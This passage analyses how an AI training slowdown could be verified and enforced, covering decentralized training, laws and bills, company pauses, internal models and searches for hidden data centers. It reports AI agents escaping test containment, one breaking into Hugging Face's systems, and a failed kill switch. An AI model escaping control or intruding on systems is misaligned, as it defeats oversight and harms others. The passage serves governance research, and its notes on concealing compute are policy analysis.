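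Monitoring internet traffic would intrude on far more people. Each of Covenant-72B's sites sent one or two gigabytes about every 21 minutes, an average of roughly 10 megabits a second, about as much as a few video calls. Encryption hides the content, so internet providers would have to look for suspicious patterns in every business's traffic, and they would often mistake backups for training. Storage providers might catch careless violators with a narrower check. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare's commercial storage service, and a storage provider could notice dozens of accounts passing around similar files at regular intervals.

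At declared sites, inspectors can slow the connection instead of watching it. The limit of 100 kilobytes a second proposed for inference servers would stretch each of these transfers from about a minute to between three and six hours. This may not be enough, because sites that exchanged updates only every 500 training steps, or about every five and a half hours at Covenant-72B's pace, could keep training during the transfer. Nobody has shown that a large model trains well with both heavy compression and such long gaps between updates, but an enforcer shouldn't assume it would fail.

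Ordinary users would hardly notice the MIRI draft's restrictions on research into split training, but the methods behind Covenant-72B are already public.

Relying on informants puts almost no burden on ordinary users, apart from an occasional inspection after a false tip. Baker and colleagues say verification has to rule out "large, decentralized collections of AI chips", although their proposals concentrate on projects with thousands of chips. They say the results of whistleblower programs depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. If one person at each site knows about the run and has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is about 30 percent with 36 sites and almost 100 percent with 640. A government could reduce its risk of being reported by operating all 36 sites remotely with a few trusted technicians.

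## Put legal duties on developers

An enforcer can learn from chips and power readings what a data center is doing today, but not what a company plans to train next month or who approved the plan. A law can require the company to disclose both. Legal duties can provide five things that hardware controls don't: a named party responsible for a training run, notice before it starts, access for outside evaluators, the power to order a stop, and penalties.

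A license would combine all of these. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both propose requiring one for training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer would apply before the run, state how much computation it planned to use and where, and name the people in charge. The regulator could require tests partway through and suspend the license if the results were alarming.

A licensing requirement also makes violations easier to prove. A regulator who found an unlicensed training run wouldn't have to show that the model was dangerous, just as police who stop an unlicensed driver don't have to show that he was driving badly. A developer can still lie in its application, so the regulator has to check the application against chip registries, cloud bills and inspectors' findings.

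### Laws, bills and promises

None of the measures in the next table requires a license to train a model.

| Measure and status | Who is responsible | Notice of training | Access for evaluators | Power to order a stop | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold | The European Commission can evaluate models or appoint experts | Restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
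| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | None | None | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | As in California | None | None | None | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| AI Kill Switch Act, in a House committee | Operators with $500 million in revenue from a large model | None | Checks after a stop order | Yes, after an incident | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order |
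| White House accord, signed in September 2026 | The companies that signed | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The EU AI Act comes closest to what a slowdown needs. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so they usually know before a training run ends that it will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can learn of it in time to ask questions. But the Commission's strongest explicit power is to take a model off the European market, which doesn't stop the developer from training it.

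The two state laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, which TensorFeed calls the first frontier AI safety and transparency law in the United States, makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's law allows 72 hours for incident reports. These deadlines may suit accident investigators, but 100,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, before any of these reports would be due.

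The state fines are also too small to deter a large developer. Renting the chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million at $2 per H100-hour, so California's maximum fine for one violation would add less than 1 percent to that cost. The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover and would be $300 million for a developer with $10 billion in yearly turnover.

All three laws have a much higher compute threshold than the MIRI draft's ban on new models, which begins at 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer could exceed that cap several times over without being subject to any of the laws.

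### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. It would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful AI systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order companies to stop inference, cut off users or shut a system down completely.

The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. It would have to preserve the model weights and confirm that it had carried out the order. DHS would then have to check, for example by inspecting the site. This check is probably the most useful part of the bill for a slowdown, because the government wouldn't have to take the company's word.

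The bill, however, covers only systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. That is about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilisation, and the FLOP figure would double if the price halved. The bill also applies only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A developer that keeps its best model to itself is therefore exempt, and so is a well-funded startup with no sales. DHS would have to update these definitions every year and could widen them.

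DHS could give an order only after an incident in which the system resisted a shutdown, hid its actions from monitors, pursued a goal that nobody intended, or caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Incidents during structured testing wouldn't count. In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the breach two days before the bill was introduced, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not cover it, because the breach began in a test and one of the models was unreleased.

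The bill therefore wouldn't allow a precautionary slowdown. Its list of actions also doesn't mention training, although an order to shut down a system might cover training.

The fines are heavier than the states'. A company without a working off switch would pay up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an order would pay up to $20 million a day. Over 100 days the larger fine could reach $2 billion, which is more than the cost of renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP (about $1.4 billion).

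Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its current session ends. The Senate blocked a similar proposal, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, in September, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Democrats won both houses in November, but Trump had said he would become "Mr. Veto" if they did, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026).

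Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken the state laws. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping stricter state laws, but the bill's text has not yet changed, according to Broadband Breakfast. A bipartisan federal proposal described in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* includes audits by government-licensed organisations and fines of $1 million per violation.

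### The White House accord and existing powers

On September 29, 2026, Trump and senior executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes its central principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Reports of the accord mention no penalty or outside enforcer. A regulator can't use the accord to stop a training run, though it may help an employee argue for better safeguards.

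The US government can already use export controls, a blunter tool. In June 2026, the Commerce Department placed them on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order covered only foreign nationals. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

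This episode is the best evidence that a government can quickly stop the use of a frontier model without a new law. But the order relied on rules about foreign access, which are a poor fit for a company that trains a model in the United States with American staff.

### Company pauses in 2026

Two developers have slowed down without being ordered to. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It acted after the Hugging Face breach and early signs that its next model, Astra, could be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller training runs continued. Two weeks later, Anthropic said it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's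 *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

These pauses placed a real burden on the companies. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it covers. But the pauses were short, and each company decided for itself what to stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both companies were slowing or delaying some work, but that "neither is stopping."

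Both companies also announced their pauses only afterwards, so nobody outside could have checked them at the time. In mid-August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Its own pause had probably already begun by then, since it followed incidents reported in late July and lasted several weeks. Whatever the reason for the timing, outsiders relying on the company's public statements would have had the wrong idea of what it was doing.

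OpenAI stopped work again after September 20, when a research model got out of a restricted training environment. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's kill switch also failed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes new safeguards for the whole life of a model. 日本時事新聞's report on the plan, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), says OpenAI now trains its models offline and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

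A regulator could make such a system a condition of a license and test it unannounced. A developer could then carry out a stop order in a minute. But the company controls the switch and decides which jobs are connected to it, so an inspector would also have to look for jobs that keep running after a test.

### Who could confirm a pause

Electricity use wouldn't reliably show a pause, because a developer that stops one training run can use the chips for another or to answer customers' questions. The enforcer needs a definition of what has to stop, and then a check of the training records against the total time the chips were in use. Inspectors could do the check with the methods for data centers, and a cloud provider could do part of it for a developer that rents its chips.

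Outside evaluators who work within the company would have a better view. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for slowing AI that would give them "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to follow. Evaluators who sit near the research teams could read internal messages, watch the job queue and notice when a team that is supposed to be idle is working.

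The evaluators' value depends on who can dismiss them and whom they may tell about their findings. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution says the arrangement is "company-controlled" until the companies settle and publish their commitments. A company could limit the evaluators' access or end their contract if they found something embarrassing. A law could prevent this by letting the regulator choose the evaluators, giving the evaluators a right to see all training records, and requiring them to report suspected violations directly to the government.

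Both developers have asked METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, to review the incidents that led to their pauses. Such a review is useful, but it doesn't check whether training stopped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

The sponsors of the New York, Illinois and California laws seem to agree. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, call on developers to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties can verify. They expect AI to advance faster than governments can act, but they don't want the framework to replace legislation.

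### Models that never leave the company

A law that applies when a developer releases a model can miss most of the development that a slowdown is meant to prevent. Suppose a company trains a model and gives only its own staff access. Staff use it to write software, run experiments and help design the next version, which is trained on the attempts that succeed. No customer sees either model, and the company can repeat the process as long as it has chips and money.

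OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees tried a model that works on long tasks, and it failed in ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to develop better tests and improve the model's alignment. This was sensible safety work, but it also shows that a developer can learn a lot about a model and change it substantially without releasing it.

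Existing rules only partly cover such models. The EU Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. The Kill Switch Act covers only systems that a company offers to others. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it leaves the assessment to them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the Californian and European rules, covers externally deployed models and "in some cases" internal ones.

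A slowdown law would have to apply from the start of training. It could require developers to register every model above a threshold, released or not, and every later improvement that used more than a set amount of computation. Evaluators stationed at each developer could run a secret set of tests on its best internal model every month. A rising score during a pause would call for an explanation, but it wouldn't prove a violation, because better software around an unchanged model can raise its score. A developer could also present an old model as its best, so the evaluators would need to see which models the staff actually use.

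### Moving abroad

Critics of national rules warn that developers will move abroad. How much developers would gain by moving depends on what they can take with them. The times in the next table are rough estimates.

| What moves | Time needed | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Minutes to hours | Security controls; the weights are of little use without chips |
| A few leading researchers | Days to weeks | Visas, families, loyalty to colleagues |
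| The company's legal seat | Months | Shareholders, taxes, rules on selling and on buying chips |
| 290 H100s | Days to weeks | Chip registry, export license |
| 100,000 H100s | Months to years | The same, plus a site with about 100 megawatts |

A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A 10-gigabit connection can transfer that in less than half an hour, so a rule that takes effect only when a company announces it is leaving the country comes too late to keep the weights there. Access controls on the weights would have to be in place beforehand.

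The chips are much harder to move. A large site's 100,000 H100s fill 12,500 servers, which weigh more than 1,500 tonnes in total. A developer would probably rent chips abroad instead, but the owners of large clusters may have no spare capacity, and their governments may want to stay on good terms with the United States. A low cap makes relocation easier, because 290 H100s fit into 37 servers, which a single truck could carry.

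A developer would gain little by changing only its legal address. The EU Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever they are based. American chip rules depend partly on a company's nationality, so a developer that stopped being American would probably lose its exemption from the new license requirement for chip sales to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. One that moved its headquarters to China would also fall under the restrictions on renting.

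Restricting market access puts no pressure on a developer that doesn't want to sell anything. Such a developer needs another source of money, and the computing alone for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost more than a billion dollars. A few investors could pay that, but a more likely sponsor is a government that hopes to get ahead by staying outside an agreement. The supply of chips is the only remaining leverage over a developer with that kind of sponsor.

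The response of developers' staff is the hardest part to predict. Some researchers would leave for a country that let them continue, while others joined their companies partly because of safety concerns and might welcome the slowdown. A government could forbid its citizens to help with banned training runs abroad, much as the United States already restricts what Americans may do for advanced Chinese chip factories. Such a rule wouldn't stop researchers who are willing never to return home, or the many who hold another citizenship.

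### Monitor the researchers

The MIRI draft also restricts some AI research, and registering chips does little to enforce those restrictions. An enforcer's main advantage is that few people have the skills to do this research. Scher and colleagues estimate tens of thousands at most.

Interviewing them all would be affordable, since 50 pairs of interviewers could see 10,000 researchers a year if each pair talked to five a week for 40 weeks. The interviewers could ask each person separately what the team is working on, then compare the answers with one another and with the records of chip use. If several specialists stopped publishing or left their employers at the same time, that would also deserve attention. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing.

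Interviews work poorly against people who have prepared their answers together, so the enforcer also needs informants. If each of 100 researchers on a forbidden project has a 1 percent chance per year of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them will is 63 percent in the first year and 95 percent within three years. But the leaders of such a project would choose people they trust and tell most of them as little as possible.

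Events in 2026 suggest that many employees of the leading companies would speak up. More than a thousand of them signed the letter asking the government to build tools for a slowdown, and Huamani and Chan mention an Anthropic researcher who resigned with a dire warning. But expressing general concern is less risky than handing over confidential evidence against an employer.

The law could reduce that risk. SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain whistleblowers, but its main protections cover employees whose job is to manage serious safety risks. An engineer who sees an undeclared training run might not qualify. The AI Kill Switch Act has no whistleblower provisions. A slowdown law could protect everyone, including contractors, and pay rewards. The US securities regulator gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases. At the Kill Switch Act's maximum penalty of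 $20 million a day, 50 days of defiance would cost a company $1 billion. Under the securities regulator's formula, an informant could receive $100 million to $300 million of that. Rewards of that size would attract false tips, which the enforcer would have to investigate without shutting down innocent companies.

### Academic freedom

University researchers would rightly object to such monitoring. Work on more efficient algorithms overlaps with ordinary mathematics and computer science, so a broad ban could affect people who have never trained a large model. Scientists who expected an interview about every new idea might avoid the whole subject, including the safety research that a slowdown is supposed to make time for.

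In the United States, a ban on publishing would also run into the constitutional protection of free speech. In 1979, the government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case months later, after similar information appeared elsewhere. An AI regulator would find it at least as hard to keep an algorithm secret once several people knew it.

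A narrower rule would restrict experiments above a certain amount of computation and leave theory and publication alone. Licenses could require companies to allow interviews of their research staff, and professors without large clusters would be exempt. This would protect most academic work, but a company could pay a university to develop the forbidden method on small models. The regulator could limit this by requiring licensed companies to disclose the research they fund.

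### Regulatory capture

The companies could also gain too much influence over the rules, a problem known as regulatory capture. They have the money, the technical knowledge and many of the people a new regulator would want to hire. In June 2026, Anthropic published a legislative proposal for testing frontier models along with an essay by Amodei. A company may well propose good rules, but it is unlikely to propose rules that mainly hurt itself.

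Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, makes this objection to Amodei's September plan, which asks the US government to let the leading developers coordinate despite antitrust law. Gomez replied that a small group of companies with similar commercial interests shouldn't write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". He has an interest in the outcome because he competes with these companies, but a cap on training could protect the leaders. They would keep the strong models they had already trained, while a smaller rival would need permission to catch up.

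Capture can also weaken enforcement, because evaluators who hope for another contract or a job with the developer they inspect have a reason to overlook violations. A regulator could assign evaluators at random, rotate them every year or two, and pay them from a levy on the whole industry. It could also bar them from working for a developer for some time after inspecting it. The regulator would still have to offer salaries that compete with the developers', because these measures would not give it enough independent expertise if everyone who understood frontier training worked for them.

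High revenue thresholds work against regulatory capture in one respect, because they put the costs on the largest companies and spare small ones. But they also leave a gap in a slowdown, because a new developer with rich investors and no sales can train a model as large as an established company's. The rule on training therefore has to depend on computation, even if the paperwork requirements depend on revenue.

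## Search for hidden projects

Licences and inspections apply only to developers and data centers that the enforcer knows about. A hidden project is AI development that uses a concealed site or concealed chips. It might use smuggled chips, or chips that the operator bought before the agreement and never declared. Finding the building is the hard part, because inspectors who reach it can easily recognize the rows of server racks and their cooling equipment.

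### Follow the chips to their owners

Scher and colleagues would begin by comparing owners' declarations with several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers. They argue that even a classified government program probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point.

Outsiders can already do part of this work. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI ownership data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call the units chips. The total matches Epoch AI's estimate of hardware sold by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives H100-equivalents as the default unit for a related dataset. The unit matters in a search because a million H100-equivalents could be just 400,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

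In the data, 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million belong to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace much of this, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They use that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s could still perform about 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, which is above every cap in the four slowdown designs. These figures are for the end of 2025. If the same share of the 60 million H100-equivalents expected by the end of 2026 is unaccounted for, the number rises to about 3 million.

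Knowing who owns the chips doesn't tell the enforcer where they are. Epoch AI has found the buildings for only about 15 percent of the 20.2 million. According to its *Methodology*, its most useful sources are satellite images, permits and company statements, and it can pay for new images of a particular place. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public data to list more than 500 systems, which it estimates account for 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing power.

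Most of the rest is probably not secret. Epoch AI's search concentrated on the largest sites, and it warns in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the many data centers under 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power. A government that can demand declarations at home would find far more there, but to check a rival's declarations it has to rely partly on the same public sources as Epoch AI and on whatever its spies can find.

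Governments can also reduce the number of chips they have to look for. Scher and colleagues suggest buying chips from their owners, or offering cheap electricity to those who move them to a monitored site. Broken chips would be worth buying too, so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere. Police could pose as buyers or sellers to catch dealers. These methods should work well against companies and smugglers, but not against a government's own project, because the police work for that government.

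### Look for cooling equipment and steady power use

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a data center needs cooling equipment, most of it outdoors. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how conspicuous this equipment is at different sizes. The last column assumes 40 percent utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling equipment | Others with similarly steady power use | FLOP in 100 days |
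|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cryptocurrency mines, paper mills, chemical plants | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Many mid-size businesses | 3.5 × 10²³ |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it has a row of cooling towers beside a small building. The computers need only about 2,000 square meters, and in the United States only 3 percent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 has chillers like those on a supermarket roof, and one with 100 fits into a 12-meter shipping container.

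Infrared images can help find larger sites. Scher and Thiergart point out that a working data center may stay at nearly the same temperature all day because its chips run constantly. But they doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centers from others, and even telling a data center from a factory may be difficult.

Electricity records have a similar limit. Most businesses use less power at night, while a data center's use is almost flat. A power company can easily notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but it could also be a cryptocurrency mine. The United States has 137 known mining sites, some of them far larger than that. Smaller loads blend in with those of ordinary customers. Utility meters also usually record consumption every 15 minutes or every hour, which is too seldom to show the one-second rhythm in a training run's power use.

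The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin and comes mainly from a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centers in satellite images. In its test, the program recognised every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). A program that could recognise half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time, so the test doesn't prove that small sites are undetectable. The test also included no data centers between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

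False alarms matter as much as misses when an enforcer searches a whole country. If a program scanned a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, inspectors would have 10,000 addresses to visit.

### Compare the limit with the caps

Suppose satellites reliably find sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents but nothing smaller. A site just under that size could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is 35 times the threshold at which the MIRI draft would ban new models and 3.5 times a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but less than 4 percent of the 10²⁷ FLOP at which *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would ban training.

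Satellites can reliably detect sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, but enforcing the MIRI draft's ban by searching would require finding sites with only 290. A 10²⁷ FLOP training run now needs 290,000 H100s, far above the detection threshold. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, about 11,000 H100s could match that run's result after three years, which is only slightly above the threshold.

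Scher and colleagues set later deadlines for smaller clusters because those will take longer to find. Authorities would have to start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day of the agreement, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would have two years to find the rest, down to 16. Even if the authorities met every deadline, many clusters could finish a forbidden run before monitoring began. By the draft's calculation, a cluster of 1,000 needs about 12 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and one of 100 needs 117 days, so clusters at the bottom of each size range would come under monitoring just in time. But a cluster of 5,000 needs little more than two days and could go unmonitored until day 10, and one of 100,000 could finish within three hours on the first day.

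The schedule is plausible for owners who cooperate, but for others it depends on methods that can detect small amounts of computing hardware. At 100 H100-equivalents or below, Scher and colleagues give satellites and power records no role and rely on purchase records, black-market surveillance and whistleblowers. Their ratings of these methods are based on judgment rather than tests.

### How an operator could hide a large site

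All these size limits depend on the operator building in the usual way. An operator who expects a search could generate its own electricity to keep the site out of the power company's records. It could also install the chips in an old factory that already has a large power connection and gives off a lot of heat. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest visiting every aluminum smelter to make sure nobody has converted it.

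Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an enforcer can't rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect sites at the upper end to be hard to conceal. Even the highest caps would therefore be vulnerable to a state that could hide a site with 100,000 H100s for about 290 days, long enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

A state could also build underground. Satellite images might show the digging, and intelligence agencies already have ways of detecting underground construction from vibrations and other physical signals. But the sensors have to be near the site, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for searching a whole country. Intercepting internet traffic helps even less, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building and the operator can disconnect the building from the internet.

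The seabed would be a poor place to hide a data center. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents under water. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be a serious problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, and technicians can't easily replace a cable inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. Satellites could also watch the shipyards and cable-laying ships during construction. Teague and colleagues think underground sites and disguised industrial buildings are more likely.

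### Combine weak clues

A hidden site also needs builders, electricians, suppliers and researchers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that intelligence agencies watch a rival's AI researchers for sudden changes in behavior and investigate possible front companies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes examining financial records as well, which could expose unusual hiring or chip rentals.

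A clue from any of these sources is usually too weak to justify a raid, but several together can be strong. Bayes' rule gives the combined effect. It starts with the odds that a building hides a data center and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each clue:

new odds = old odds × (share of hidden sites with the clue ÷ share of other buildings with it)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 50,000 industrial buildings and five of them hide data centers. Without further evidence, the odds that any one building hides a data center are about 1 to 10,000.

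| Clue | Hidden sites with it | Other buildings with it | Likelihood ratio | Odds after this clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More cooling than the declared business needs | 60% | 3% | 20 | 1 to 500 |
| Steady power use day and night | 80% | 8% | 10 | 1 to 50 |
| Owner linked to a suspicious server purchase | 50% | 2% | 25 | 1 to 2 |

Although no single clue raises the chance of a hidden project above about 1 in 400, together the clues raise it to 1 in 3, which is surely enough to justify a visit.

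Only 24 percent of hidden sites show all three clues, so an enforcer who waited for all three would find, on average, about one of the five. Inspectors who visited every building with at least two clues would find three or four, but they would also inspect about 225 innocent businesses. A national authority could easily do that many inspections, although it might be too many for a treaty body that needs the host government's permission for every visit.

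The multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent. Koopmanschap and Barten treat visible cooling and power use as independent signs, but a cold-storage warehouse has a lot of cooling equipment and uses power all night because it has to keep goods cold. Suppose steady power use is only twice as common among hidden sites as among other buildings with excess cooling. The final odds then fall to 1 to 10, or a chance of about 9 percent.

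Independence between detection methods matters just as much when a search finds nothing. Suppose one government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that another has a hidden project, and it searches with three methods that each have a 50 percent chance of exposing such a project. If the methods are independent and all three find nothing, the chance that a project exists falls to about 3 percent. If whatever defeats one method also defeats the other two, it falls only to about 11 percent.

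Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence as largely independent. That seems optimistic when security services have chosen a project's staff for their loyalty, because loyalty would keep them from reporting the project, help them hide it in interviews and make them hard to recruit as spies. Purchase records and satellite images don't depend on staff loyalty, so they would add more assurance than another method that does.

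### Two programs that stayed secret

The Soviet biological weapons program gives some reason for pessimism about informants. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and the following year it created Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian organisation for drugs and vaccines, to develop biological weapons. The program grew to employ tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. Western intelligence agencies had suspicions about the program, but they learned its scale only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

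Iraq hid a nuclear weapons program for about a decade while a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Thousands of people worked on it. International inspectors regularly visited the nuclear research center at Tuwaitha, but they checked only the material Iraq had declared, and scientists did secret work in other buildings on the same site. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the Gulf War began in January 1991, and UN inspectors later found more than twenty.

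Inspectors found Iraq's hidden uranium enrichment program because Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. A defector described large magnetic machines for enriching uranium, and laboratories found traces of enriched uranium on the clothes of hostages whom Iraq had held at Tuwaitha. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying the machines away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites the discovery as the moment when the limits of monitoring only declared sites became clear.

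The Soviet case also suggests that a 1 percent chance per year of any one person reporting a secret project can be far too high an estimate. Suppose only 1,000 people in the Soviet program knew its true purpose. It took 16 years for one of them to expose it, which suggests a yearly chance of about 1 in 16,000 per person. At that rate, a project with 100 people would have less than a 1 percent chance of exposure each year. One case can't establish a reliable rate, and Soviet scientists had few safe ways to talk. Still, an enforcer shouldn't assume that a large staff guarantees a leak.

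A hidden AI project might need far fewer people than either program. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers AI research harder to detect than past weapons programs because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are data centers and chips, and it needs relatively few chips.

Other differences favor the enforcer. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and inspectors in Iraq had little right to look beyond declared material. A slowdown agreement could let inspectors visit any suspicious building from the start. AI chips also come from a handful of factories that keep sales records, whereas a biological weapons program can grow its own bacteria. Both programs are famous because they stayed secret for so long, so they are weak evidence of how often states try to hide something and fail.

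### Small and slow enough to fail

MIRI argues that the enforcer doesn't have to find every chip. One of its researchers guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. A hidden project using them would fail if it stayed too small and too slow to produce superintelligence before someone discovered it. It couldn't easily buy more chips, its old ones would gradually break, and any expansion would create new purchases, power use and witnesses. It would also have to recruit from a small group of experts whom other governments were watching.

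Iraq's nuclear program fits this argument quite well. Secrecy and import controls pushed Iraq toward slow, cumbersome methods, and after a decade it still hadn't made enough enriched uranium for a bomb. The Soviet bioweapons program is a counterexample, since it succeeded in producing anthrax and other agents on an industrial scale.

The strength of the reply depends on where in MIRI's range the true number of missing chips falls. If one project controlled all of them, it could perform between 3.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. The largest current training runs would be around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP if they have kept growing fivefold a year. In 100 days, the hidden project could therefore complete between less than 1 percent and a third of such a run, and at the high end it could match the whole run in about 290 days. Even the low estimate is far above the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so in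 its reply MIRI gives up on enforcing that limit everywhere and relies on the danger starting at a much larger amount of compute.

The search for hidden chips also relies on slow progress in algorithms. Even if a tenth of the chips failed every year, a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency would multiply their combined output by 2.7 each year. After four years, about 9,000 surviving chips from an original 14,000 could do the work of more than 700,000 chips today. The search can therefore support a long slowdown only if research is also limited.

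Nobody outside a hidden project would know how far it had come. One proposal is for the treaty body to run a supervised "shadow" project with as many chips as the hidden one might have. This would give governments a better idea of the danger, but if the shadow project succeeded, the treaty body would have built the kind of AI the agreement was meant to prevent.

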